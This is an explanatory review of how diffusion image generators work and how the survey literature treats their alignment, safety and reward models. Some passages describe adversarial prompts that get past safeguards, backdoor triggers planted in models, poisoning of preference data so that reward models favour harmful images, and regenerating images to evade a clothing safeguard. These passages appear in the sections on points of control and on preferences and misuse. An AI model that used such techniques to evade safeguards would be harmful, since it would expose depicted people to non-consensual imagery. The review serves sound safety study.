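# Safety, alignment and misuse robustness of diffusion image-generation models: what the survey literature covers

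## How does a diffusion model make an image, and where can it be controlled?

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images by removing noise. It starts from an array of random numbers and removes a little noise at each step until a picture remains, usually one that fits a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and run, works this way, as do OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report that Stable Diffusion alone had produced over 12 billion images, 80% of the AI images then on the internet.

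The same models can produce sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as violent and hateful images. Developers train the models to produce images people prefer and build safeguards against harmful ones, but some users try to defeat those safeguards. All of this work acts on some part of the process that turns noise into an image, so this section starts with that process.

### Adding noise, then learning to remove it

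Training starts with damage. Take an image, written as an array of numbers $z_0$, and put it through $T$ small steps. Each step shrinks the array slightly and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise:

$$q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,z_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\big)$$

Here $\beta_t$ is a small number that the developer fixes in advance. This is the forward process, and it involves no learning at all.

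Nobody has to run the steps one at a time. Write $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$. After two steps the accumulated noise has variance $\alpha_2\beta_1 + \beta_2$, which simplifies to $1-\alpha_1\alpha_2$. The pattern continues, so a single formula jumps straight to any step:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

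Suppose every $\beta_t$ is 0.01. After 100 steps, the original image has a weight of about 0.61 and the noise about 0.80, and a viewer could still make out some shapes. After 1,000 steps, the image's weight is below 0.01, and the result is effectively noise.

The network, $\epsilon_\theta$, learns to estimate the noise in such a mixture. For each training example, the developer's code picks an image and its caption, picks a random step $t$, draws some noise $\epsilon$ and mixes it in. The network receives the mixture, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and outputs its estimate. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the estimate, averaged over many such draws:

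$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\rVert^2\,\big]$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ only to shrink this number. Some versions predict the clean image or the previous step instead of the noise, as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains. The choice matters less than it seems, because rearranging the mixing formula gives an estimate of the clean image from $z_t$ and an estimate of the noise.

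Removing all the predicted noise in one step would produce a blur, because a very noisy array is compatible with a huge number of clean images, and the estimate with the lowest squared error is roughly their average. So the sampler starts with pure noise $z_T$, removes only part of the predicted noise to get $z_{T-1}$, runs the network again on that slightly cleaner result, and repeats until it reaches $z_0$. Different starting noise gives a different picture for the same prompt.

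### Latent diffusion and flow matching

Early text-to-image models such as GLIDE ran this process on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Latent diffusion moved it into a compressed representation, called latent space. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao et al., 2024) treats that move as the milestone that made text-to-image models practical.

Stable Diffusion, the standard example, has three parts. An autoencoder converts between pixels and the compressed array. Its encoder compresses the training images, and its decoder turns the final $z_0$ into a visible picture. A text encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions, converts the prompt into the numbers $c$. The denoising network removes noise in the compressed space, as described above. Developers can change one part without changing the others, for example the text encoder but not the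 denoising network.

Flow matching is closely related to diffusion, and many recent generators use it. It replaces the schedule of $\beta$'s with a path from image to noise, in the simplest case a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1. The network learns the direction along that line, $\epsilon - z_0$, again with a squared-error loss. To make an image, the sampler starts at the noise end and follows the learned direction backwards. Stable Diffusion 3 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1, both from 2024, are flow-matching models. Most of what follows applies to them as well, but the basic flow sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise is drawn, so training methods that rely on randomness at every step need adapting.

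### Guidance

A denoising network that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it weakly. The usual remedy, classifier-free guidance, runs the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ($\varnothing$), and then exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing, t)\big]$$

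The guidance scale $s$ is greater than 1. For example, if the unconditional prediction for one number in the array is 0.2, the conditional prediction is 0.3 and the scale is 7.5, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. A scale of 1 would give the conditional prediction, 0.3. Very high scales tend to produce garish, similar-looking pictures because the guided values lie far outside the range between the two predictions. Some safety methods use the same arithmetic to push a sample away from an unwanted concept.

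### What imitation leaves out

The loss doesn't measure whether a person would like the picture or whether it would hurt anyone. It is just as low when the network accurately denoises an abusive photograph as when it accurately denoises a landscape.

The model learns to follow prompts to some extent because captions help it predict images. But web captions limit this ability, since they often leave out how many objects there are or which one is red. Lamba and colleagues list wrong counts and wrong colours among the typical failures. They also report that models may produce unrequested explicit or violent images and reproduce stereotypes from the training data. Liu and colleagues also attribute these problems to training, because its objective does not guarantee that outputs match human intentions.

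That argument is sound about the training objective, but how much harmful material a model can produce also depends on what was in its training data.

### Alignment, safety and robustness

Lamba and colleagues define alignment as modifying a model so that its outputs follow specified human preferences or values. Their definition covers matching the user's intent, producing images that people find attractive or realistic, and avoiding offensive or unsafe content. They treat safety as the part of alignment that aims to prevent harmful outcomes.

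The nested parts of alignment can conflict. If someone asks for a nude picture of a colleague, a model that produces it follows the user's clear intent but fails on safety. A model can therefore score better on following prompts and pleasing viewers while becoming no safer, or less safe.

"Robustness" is more confusing because the literature uses it in two senses. Zhang and colleagues use it to mean that a model keeps producing images with the right content when prompts vary. Their examples of failure are prompts with several objects, typos, and a result in which five random characters significantly changed the picture. They classify deliberate misuse under safety. Lamba and colleagues use "robustness to misuse" to mean that people who want forbidden images cannot easily get them.

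The attacks that researchers study reflect this distinction. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the image wrong in any way, while in a targeted attack, the attacker tries to get specific forbidden content past the safeguards. A model's resistance to one predicts little about its resistance to the other. A model that handles odd phrasing well might even be easier to misuse, because it also handles oddly phrased forbidden requests. From here on, robustness means resistance to deliberate misuse unless stated otherwise.

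### Five points of control

Developers can intervene in five places, and each corresponds to something in the process above.

1. Training data. Removing images or captions before training changes what the network learns to imitate.
2. Weights. Further training changes $\theta$, either to favour images that people prefer (often with a reward model, a network that scores images in place of human judges) or to erase a concept.
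3. Sampling. The weights stay as they are, and the developer alters the noise prediction at each step, as guidance does.
4. The prompt. A filter refuses or rewrites the request before generation starts.
5. The finished image. A classifier inspects the result and can withhold it from the user.

Zhang and colleagues divide safety defences more coarsely, into external safeguards that detect or correct a malicious prompt and internal ones that modify the model's parameters and features. The five-part division makes it easier to see who holds each control. A company that runs a generator on its own servers holds all five. Once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can decide how to sample, whether to run a filter, and whether to train the model further. The only thing they can't control is the original choice of training data, though they can add new data.

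Commercial products combine several of these controls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes filtering the training data, checking requests with a language model before generation, and running a second model that monitors the inputs and the finished image. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists dataset filtering and product-level safety filters, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which change the model's weights.

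### Which current generators are diffusion models?

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws*, OpenAI and Google traded first place in early 2026 on Image Arena, a leaderboard that ranks image generators by people's votes, until OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 took a wide lead that spring. As their products have improved, the two companies have disclosed less about their architecture.

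Google's plainest statement about architecture concerns an older model, Imagen 4. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, last updated in May 2025, states that the model uses latent diffusion and calls this the "de facto standard approach" for image and video models. Google's better-known generators now belong to the Gemini family and are nicknamed Nano Banana. Google DeepMind says that Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, builds on Gemini 3 Pro, a model that handles text and images together, and refers readers to that model's card for the architecture. The entry for Nano Banana 2 in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* follows the same pattern. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes that system as a transformer with an "undisclosed rendering model", so outsiders know what kind of network interprets the request but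 not what generates the pixels. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index shows an October 2026 update for Nano Banana 2.1, and Alessio and Segaran (2026) announced its successor in *Nano Banana 3 brings precise creative control to your images* on 8 December.

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator with one built into GPT-4o. OpenAI (2025) described the new system as autoregressive and contrasted it with DALL·E, "which operates as a diffusion model". An autoregressive model produces an image as a sequence of pieces, or tokens, and predicts each from the ones before it, much as a language model writes text.

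Even so, the system may still use diffusion. A sample picture in OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) shows a whiteboard diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer, then through diffusion, to pixels. In that design, an autoregressive model would plan the image and a diffusion model would render it, but a sample picture is only a hint that the system works this way. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025), an outside evaluation, sketches several possible decoders for the system and labels them speculation.

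In spring 2026, OpenAI stopped hinting at how its image generators work. It declined to say whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a diffusion model, an autoregressive model or a hybrid, The Next Web reported, and the later system card for Images 2.5 does not cover architecture either. By mid-2026, Images 2.0 led Arena's vote-based text-to-image leaderboard with 1,386 points, and Google's Nano Banana 2 Lite was fifth with 1,250, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, also from DeepLearning.AI.

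This limits how far findings about one system apply to another. Most published attacks and defences use Stable Diffusion, as Zhang and colleagues note, because it is open and widely deployed. Prompt filters and image filters sit outside the generator, so findings about them can apply to a product with a different architecture. Findings about edited weights or altered sampling concern denoising networks and may not hold for a model that generates tokens.

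OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts its staff had designed to provoke violations. In the sexual-content category, the main model returned a safe image for 10.4% of the prompts, the safeguards blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% led to a violating image that would have reached the user. Because the safeguards blocked most of these prompts, the 0.52% measures OpenAI's whole system, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that diffusion models are safe.

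## What do the surveys cover, and what do they leave out?

OpenAI's tests apply to one company's product. For the wider field, the usual starting point is a survey, which is an organized review of the published research on a subject. Researchers have written at least nine surveys since 2024 that are relevant to the alignment or safety of diffusion models.

Three of the surveys are about alignment. Liu and colleagues wrote the first version of theirs in 2024, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2026. Lamba and colleagues wrote theirs in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2025) covers image editing as well as generation. *Computer Science Review* published the journal version, *Preference alignment on diffusion models*, in February 2026.

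Another three surveys deal with attacks or with trustworthiness in general. One is the attack survey by Chenyu Zhang and colleagues. The others are *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) and *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yi Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

The remaining three date from 2025. *Safety at Scale* is about large models and agents of all kinds, *Responsible Diffusion* is about safety, ethics and trust in diffusion models, and *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* is about suppressing concepts. The table compares the other six.

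| Survey | Scope | Dates | Way of sorting the field | Open problems include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Human preferences, mostly in text-to-image models | First version 2024; paper count 15 January 2026 | Reinforcement learning (training by reward), direct training on preferences, steering during sampling | Conflicting preferences; scarce human feedback; models that judge their own images |
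| Lamba and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, reward models and some safety training | 2025; revised 19 May 2026 | Source of feedback, its form, how training uses it, handling of over-optimisation, whether safety is an explicit constraint | Several goals at once; less feedback; adversarial prompts; changing norms; interpretable reward models |
| Wu and colleagues | Preferences in image generation and editing | Preprint February 2025; journal February 2026 | When data collection happens, training strategy, source of feedback, whether the method changes the prompt or the image model | Computing cost; costly preference data; competing and subjective goals |
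| Chenyu Zhang and colleagues | Adversarial prompts and defences | Preprints up to 1 June 2024 | Attacks by aim, knowledge and size of change to the prompt; defences by external or internal | Attacks that are harder to notice; defences against every kind of adversarial prompt |
| Truong and colleagues | Attacks on diffusion models and countermeasures | 2024 | Type of attack | Detecting tampered models; filters that are easy to bypass |
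| Yi Zhang and colleagues | Six properties, from fairness to privacy | First version 2024; includes papers from 2025 | Each property by four activities: finding flaws, checking against a specification, measuring, fixing | Few defences against tampering; no unified explanation of why models memorise training images |

The attack survey is becoming dated, because Chenyu Zhang and colleagues stopped considering preprints nine months before OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. The alignment surveys are more current, and the one by Lamba and colleagues includes methods from 2026.

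The teams also chose papers differently. Yi Zhang and colleagues searched by keyword and excluded papers that were not peer reviewed or were shorter than four pages, which left 98. Chenyu Zhang's team picked preprints by hand for quality and novelty. The three alignment surveys have no section on paper selection. A topic's absence from one of these surveys is only weak evidence that nobody has studied it.

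### How much alignment research concerns images?

Liu and colleagues counted papers in January 2026 and found that 93.5% of alignment studies concerned language models and 6.5% concerned diffusion models. They take this as a sign that diffusion model alignment is a young field that needs more work.

Their only description of the method is a footnote that names Google Scholar and the date. It doesn't give the search terms or the number of papers, so nobody can repeat the count. The choice of search terms could change the result a lot. In image research, "alignment" often means only that a picture matches its prompt, which would inflate the figure for diffusion models. But a paper about erasing concepts or blocking adversarial prompts may never use the word.

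Much of the gap also comes from the larger number of papers on language models overall. In the same count, language models accounted for 89.4% of the papers on either kind of model and diffusion models for 10.6%, a ratio of 8.4 to 1. Among alignment studies, the ratio is 14.4 to 1. A paper on language models was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to concern alignment as a paper on diffusion models. If the count is sound, alignment does get less attention in image research, but the difference relative to each field's size is much smaller than 14.4 to 1.

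### Five open problems

Lamba and colleagues close their survey with five problems that they consider unsolved.

Most methods raise a single score or the sum of several scores. If one image gets 9 for beauty and 2 for safety, and another gets 5 for each, the unsafe image has the higher sum, 11 to 10. Training on one goal after another doesn't fix this, since later training may undo progress on the earlier goal. Lamba and colleagues suggest plotting the trade-off so that developers can see how much of one quality they give up for another. But they also observe that safety involves hard limits, meaning content that must never appear, and no weighted sum guarantees such a limit.

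**Less human feedback.** Paying people to compare images is expensive. Active learning reduces the number of comparisons by asking people only about pairs where the reward model's prediction is uncertain, with a preference near 50%. Lamba and colleagues suggest that reaching comparable alignment with half as many queries, for example, would be a worthwhile gain. But the uncertain pairs may be unusual, and the model could then adapt to prompts that few people write. AI judges cost less than human ones, but the generator may learn the AI judge's biases.

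**Robustness to adversarial prompts.** A robust model stays safe even when users deliberately try to get around its safeguards. Lamba and colleagues describe a game in which one system searches for prompts that cause violations while the generator trains to resist them. Too much of this training could worsen the images produced for harmless requests, so they want developers to track the quality of ordinary images as well as the rate of unsafe ones. The only existing work they cite on this problem is Focus-N-Fix, which repairs unsafe regions of an image, and they acknowledge that it doesn't primarily address adversarial prompts.

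**Changing norms.** Preferences and social norms shift after a model's release, and new kinds of content appear. Retraining from scratch each time is expensive, while updating an existing model can damage what it learned before. Small add-ons to the model would make changes cheaper and easier to manage. Users also give unintentional feedback when, for example, they edit an image or ask for another version. Lamba and colleagues warn that such signals are noisy. They could also be misleading about safety, because someone who keeps regenerating an image to get around a safeguard that clothed the person in it can look like an ordinary dissatisfied user.

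**Interpretable reward models.** A reward model usually outputs one number. If it rated problems separately, such as a missing object or possibly offensive content, developers could see which rating a generator had learned to exploit. But this requires people to explain their choices, and collecting the choices alone is already difficult.

The other alignment surveys overlap with this list. Liu and colleagues also call for methods that handle conflicting preferences and need less annotation. Wu and colleagues add the cost of computing, and the abstract of their journal version adds the risk of amplifying bias. Of the three teams, only Lamba and colleagues list resistance to adversarial prompts as a separate open problem. But in their five problems, they largely assume that the developer still controls the model, which is no longer true once anyone can download the weights.

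### Preferences and misuse

The alignment surveys say little about misuse. Wu and colleagues give it part of one paragraph near the end. Lamba and colleagues put safety in their title and make it one of their five axes for sorting the field, but they organize the review by training method, and safety shares one short section with methods that correct particular regions of an image. Of the 21 methods in their comparison table, only Focus-N-Fix and AlignGuard explicitly target safety. AlignGuard trains on pairs of images in which one is safer than the other. For many of the other methods, the safety entry amounts to saying that the method could target safety if someone supplied a reward that measures it.

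Liu and colleagues cover more about safety than their outline suggests. They report that further training on harmless data can bring back suppressed unsafe concepts. They also describe an attack in which someone adds innocent-looking examples to a preference dataset so that the reward model learns to favour harmful images. Both are serious problems for anyone who relies on preference training for safety, but none of the three directions they recommend for future research focuses on either.

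In their chapter on metrics, Chenyu Zhang and colleagues judge a defence by whether a classifier still finds the forbidden content, whether harmless prompts still give matching pictures, and how realistic the pictures look. They, in turn, leave out reward models trained on human preferences, although researchers had published several in 2023. A defence could therefore pass all of these tests and still give users pictures they like less.

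But the literature doesn't divide neatly into two halves, because two of the six surveys are mostly about something else. Truong and colleagues sort attacks into three groups, and only adversarial attacks resemble the misuse described so far. The other two are:

- Backdoor attacks, in which someone tampers with a model so that a secret trigger makes it produce an image of the attacker's choosing.
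- Membership inference, in which someone works out whether a particular image was in the training data. Truong and colleagues describe an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, in which this attack identified over 70% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Against leading image classifiers, the same technique identified fewer than 20% at that error rate.

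Yi Zhang and colleagues' survey of "trustworthy" image generators covers robustness, fairness, security, privacy, factuality and explainability. They use "security" to mean protection against backdoors and "robustness" to mean steady output, not resistance to misuse. None of the six properties is about refusing to make harmful images, and the survey has no category for sexual images of real people.

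There are at least three bodies of work: one on preferences, one on users who want forbidden images, and one on tampering, leaks and bias. The first two overlap mainly in Lamba and colleagues' survey and in a few pages of Liu and colleagues'. As a result, one team can show that people prefer its model's pictures, and another that its safeguard blocks a set of prompts, without anyone checking whether the preference training made the model easier to misuse.

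### Editing, conversations, products and the people in the pictures

Image editing matters for safety because the user supplies a picture, which may show a real person. The surveys give it little space, even the one by Wu and colleagues, whose title mentions editing. Their main table lists 36 methods and marks four as editing methods. One of the four comes from *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with RL*, whose title suggests generation rather than editing. Another edits images to give robots visual goals. Liu and colleagues cover image editing in one short paragraph about one method.

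The surveys barely cover multi-turn use, in which someone refines an image over several requests. Chenyu Zhang and colleagues define an attack as a change to a prompt, so their framework doesn't cover a series of requests that each look harmless on their own. Wu and colleagues mention DiffChat, which improves prompts interactively, but its rewards concern aesthetics, user preferences and keeping the content intact.

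None of the six surveys organises its material around a deployed product, in which the generator, filters and monitoring work together. The papers they review contain little material on such products. In Yi Zhang and colleagues' table of 16 papers on fairness, 13 list Stable Diffusion as the only model. Most public preference datasets also contain images from versions of Stable Diffusion, according to Liu and colleagues, who warn that using them to align a different generator, such as Midjourney, can fail badly.

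The surveys' largest omission is the perspective of the people depicted. Liu and colleagues compare eight preference datasets, whose judgements come from users, annotators or GPT-4 Vision, an OpenAI model that can read images. None come from the people in the pictures. That is reasonable for pictures of objects, but when a picture shows a real person undressed, the viewer's preference is irrelevant, and a reward model trained on viewers' choices cannot represent consent.

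The surveys also discuss real people in other contexts. Yi Zhang and colleagues consider their privacy, because models can leak training data. Chenyu Zhang and colleagues list a test set of 200 celebrities whose faces Stable Diffusion reproduces so well that a detector recognises them with over 99% accuracy. That set can be used to check whether a developer has removed a famous face from a model, but not what happens when a user uploads a photograph of a classmate.

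### Why the surveys need checking

Surveys summarize hundreds of papers and sometimes make mistakes. Lamba and colleagues credit Diffusion-DPO, a widely used method for training directly on preference pairs, to "Miao et al.", but the citation beside that name is to Wallace and colleagues. Liu's and Wu's teams also credit Wallace and colleagues.

Lamba and colleagues' account of preference datasets has larger problems. They describe a 2023 conference paper by Xiaoshi Wu and colleagues as the source of HPS v2, a reward model, and of the 798,090 human choices behind it. Liu and colleagues list two datasets, each with its own paper. The earlier one has 25,205 choices from users of a Discord channel, and the later one has the 798,090 choices, from 57 paid annotators. Lamba and colleagues appear to have merged them. Anyone relying on their version would be wrong about who made the choices, which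 matters for a model meant to represent human taste.

They also credit the same team with PickScore, another reward model, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Kirstain and colleagues, the creators of the Pick-a-Pic dataset. They also give that dataset's size as "tens of thousands" of prompt-image pairs in one place and more than 851,000 pairwise preferences in another.

The surveys sometimes disagree even when none of them is obviously careless. All three alignment surveys describe a 2023 paper by Kimin Lee and colleagues, one of the first attempts to train an image generator on human feedback. Lamba and colleagues report that the feedback consisted of comparisons and that training weighted each image by the exponential of its reward. Wu and colleagues report yes-or-no feedback and classify the paper as direct preference optimisation, a family of methods that doesn't use a reward model.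 Liu and colleagues report that the weight was the reward itself. Under their formula, an image with a reward of 0 has no influence on training, whereas Lamba and colleagues' formula gives it a weight of 1. Readers would need to check the original paper to find out which description is right.

Other slips are conceptual. For example, Wu and colleagues treat GFlowNets as another name for consistency models, but a GFlowNet learns to produce objects in proportion to their reward, while a consistency model learns to make an image in very few steps.

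Chenyu Zhang and colleagues write that a higher perplexity means a more natural sentence, which is backwards. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a piece of text, so natural sentences tend to score low and gibberish high. The paper's own formula correctly gives likely sentences a lower value. A reader who followed the text instead of the formula would pick out the most garbled adversarial prompts as the ones most likely to pass for ordinary requests.

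## How do people's choices between images become a score?

Reward models usually learn from people's choices between images rather than from numerical scores, because one person's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, while almost anyone can say which of two pictures they like better. Each training example usually contains a prompt, two or more images made from it, and a person's choice.

Some datasets record a pick between two images, while others record a pick out of four or a full ranking. A ranking produces many comparisons, since ordering four images settles six pairs and ordering nine settles 36. The simplest feedback is a like or dislike for a single image, which Kimin Lee's team used in the 2023 experiment that the surveys describe differently. According to *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), Lee's crowd workers judged whether an image was good or bad, and the team trained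 on 30,000 such examples. Lamba and colleagues therefore appear to be wrong that the feedback consisted of comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to turn choices into scores comes from two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. As Liu and colleagues present it, the reward model $r$ gives each image $x$ a score for the prompt $c$, and the difference between two scores determines the chance that a person prefers the first image:

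$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x_1) - r(c,x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual winner, $x_w$, over the loser, $x_l$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(c,x_w) - r(c,x_l)\big)$$

Suppose the first image scores 1.2 and the second scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model gives the first image a 0.69 probability of winning. The loss is 0.37 if the first image wins and 1.17 if the second does. In the second case, training pushes the scores in the opposite direction and more than twice as hard.

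The prediction depends only on the difference between two scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as any other pair 0.8 apart. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no line above which an image is acceptable. When both images in a pair humiliate a real person, people still choose one, and training raises its score relative to the other.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. If 60 people out of 100 prefer the first image, the best-fitting difference in scores is log(60/40), or about 0.41, whether all 100 found the choice difficult or two groups felt strongly in opposite directions.

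### The datasets of 2023

Four influential preference datasets appeared between March and June 2023. Wu, Sun and colleagues built the first, HPD v1, from the chat history of a Discord channel where people used Stable Diffusion through a bot (*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, 2023). A user typed a prompt, the bot returned up to four images, and the user sent one back for refinement. The team treated that image as preferred, although a user might send back a promising image rather than the best one. The resulting reward model, HPS v1, identified the chosen image 43.5% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people and 26.1% for random guessing.

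For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data annotation company. They took prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of users' prompts and the images made from them, with four to nine images per prompt. Annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then ranked the images. Over two months, this produced 136,892 comparisons on 8,878 prompts. The ImageReward model learned from the rankings, so harmlessness affected its scores only to the extent that it affected how annotators ranked the images.

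Liu and colleagues' table lists 273,784 images for this dataset. That can't be right, since 8,878 prompts with at most nine images each would give at most about 80,000. The figure is exactly twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that they counted each image once for every pair it appeared in.

For Pick-a-Pic, Kirstain and colleagues built a web app and recruited users through social media. The app showed users two images generated from their own prompt and asked them to choose one or mark a tie. It then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again. The version used in their experiments had 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users. Training for their reward model, PickScore, counts a tie as half a win for each image, so the loss for a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal.

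The fourth dataset was HPD v2, which Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) describe in *Human Preference Score v2*. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite DiffusionDB prompts because too many of the originals requested the same few styles. About 15% named the artist Greg Rutkowski. They also used captions from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs. Fifty-seven contractors ranked images from nine generators, along with some real photographs.

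The 798,090 choices are not fully independent, because they come from only 111,515 rankings. For training, one person ranked each of 107,515 groups of four images, which gives 645,090 pairs. For testing, ten people ranked each of 400 larger groups, which gives the other 153,000. The abstract refers to "433,760 pairs of images", and Lamba and colleagues repeat this, but the group sizes show that 433,760 is the number of individual images.

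### Reward models built on vision-language models

Early reward models started from CLIP or BLIP, a similar network. Newer ones often start from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) starts from the seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL. Its training dataset, HPD v3, has 1.17 million comparisons and adds images from newer generators, high-quality photographs and choices by Midjourney users. Outside the Midjourney part, 9 to 19 people judged each pair.

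HPSv3 predicts a mean and a spread for each score. A wide spread pulls the predicted probability towards 50%, so an uncertain model is penalised less when an annotator makes an odd choice. On the HPD v3 test set, replacing CLIP with the larger Qwen2-VL raised accuracy from 63.5% to 76.3% with an ordinary loss, and predicting the spread raised it only slightly further, to 76.9%. A two-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL reached only 66.3%, so switching to a vision-language model doesn't produce the full gain by itself.

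Newer generators create a further problem, because a reward model may not have been trained on images as good as theirs. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends HPSv3 with 212,000 comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator. It also estimates from each image how capable the generator was, and adjusts the score to match. Accuracy on HPD v3 rose to 86.7%. Some of this gain could come from recognising which generator made an image, since HPD v3 compares images from different generators. But that can't explain all of the gain, because accuracy also rose on pairs where both images came from Qwen-Image.

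The largest recent collection of people's choices comes from public votes on the Arena leaderboard. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on about 5 million of these votes. The votes were cast between April 2025 and June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators.

The table shows how often several reward models pick the same image as people. The figures come from Ma and colleagues, *HPSv3++* and the original papers. The last row shows how well people do at the same task.

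| Accuracy (%) on | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| HPSv3++ | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 |
| Another person | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

On ImageReward's test set, two annotators agree only 65.3% of the time, so a model that scores 66% does about as well as a person. A model can outscore individuals because it learns the average taste of many people. Kirstain et al. call PickScore "superhuman" because it scored 70.5% and expert annotators scored 68.0%. But those experts were the team's friends and colleagues, and they didn't know what the original user had in mind.

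Accuracy also depends on how different the images are. In HPD v2, annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but only 65.2% when comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion. HPS v2's higher accuracy (83.3%, against 70.5% for PickScore) therefore doesn't mean that it predicts people's choices better. The 83.3% is also probably slightly too high, since Xiaoshi Wu and colleagues chose their training settings to maximise accuracy on the same test set.

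### Whose preferences are these?

HPD v1 reflects the preferences of people who were already using Stable Diffusion on Discord. Pick-a-Pic has a broader source, but its users also chose to take part, and active users could contribute many choices. Xiaoshi Wu's team found that 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's examples came from prompts repeated more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues reduce the influence of these prompts by giving them less weight in training, but this doesn't make the users more representative.

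Hiring annotators avoids self-selection, but the group can still be narrow. Of HPD v2's 57 contractors, 37 were between 25 and 35 years old. The paper lists them as experts in its comparison table but describes them in the text as average annotators with no special training in art. It acknowledges in its limitations section that the data may carry their biases.

The datasets are also narrow because they rely heavily on Stable Diffusion images. Liu and colleagues point out that reward models tend to do best on the dataset they were trained on. The table supports this, with PickScore's accuracy falling from 79.8% on HPD v2 to 65.6% on HPD v3, which includes newer generators. HPSv3++, by contrast, does better than HPSv3 on HPD v3 but slightly worse on the older ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic tests.

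The HPD v1, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 datasets were all filtered to remove sexual or otherwise unsafe material, though imperfectly in Pick-a-Pic's case. The filtering was reasonable, but it leaves few comparisons between a safe image and an unsafe one, so a reward model trained on such data has little basis for preferring the safe one.

### One score for several qualities

A preference combines beauty, realism and faithfulness to the prompt, and these can conflict. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often selected more attractive images than CLIP did, sometimes ones that followed the prompt less closely. The appendix to *DPOK* (2023), a paper on training generators with rewards, reports that ImageReward's agreement with people was 86% for colours, 80% for locations and 74% for counts, but 65% for complex prompts that users had written.

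The problem persists with better networks. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that widely used reward models do poorly on tests of counting, attributes and relations. Training on preferences makes even a strong vision-language model worse at these tasks. A plausible reason is that people often choose the prettier picture, so the model learns to give less weight to details such as the number of cats.

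The proposed remedy is to pair one image with two prompts, instead of one prompt with two images. Only one of the prompts is accurate, so the choice can't depend on how beautiful the image is. Mixing both kinds of pair improved both visual reasoning and preference prediction. When the resulting reward model picked the best of several images, it raised scores on GenEval, a test of prompts with several objects, by an average of 4.0%. It outperformed HPSv3, whose training set had six times as many preference pairs.

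Some work also collects separate judgements on different aspects of an image. Liu and colleagues describe MHP, in which 210 crowd workers made 918,315 choices between images based on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality. They also describe RichHF-18K, in which 27 trained annotators marked the faulty regions of an image and the words of the prompt that it had missed. *HPSv3++* collects separate choices for aesthetics and for following the prompt.

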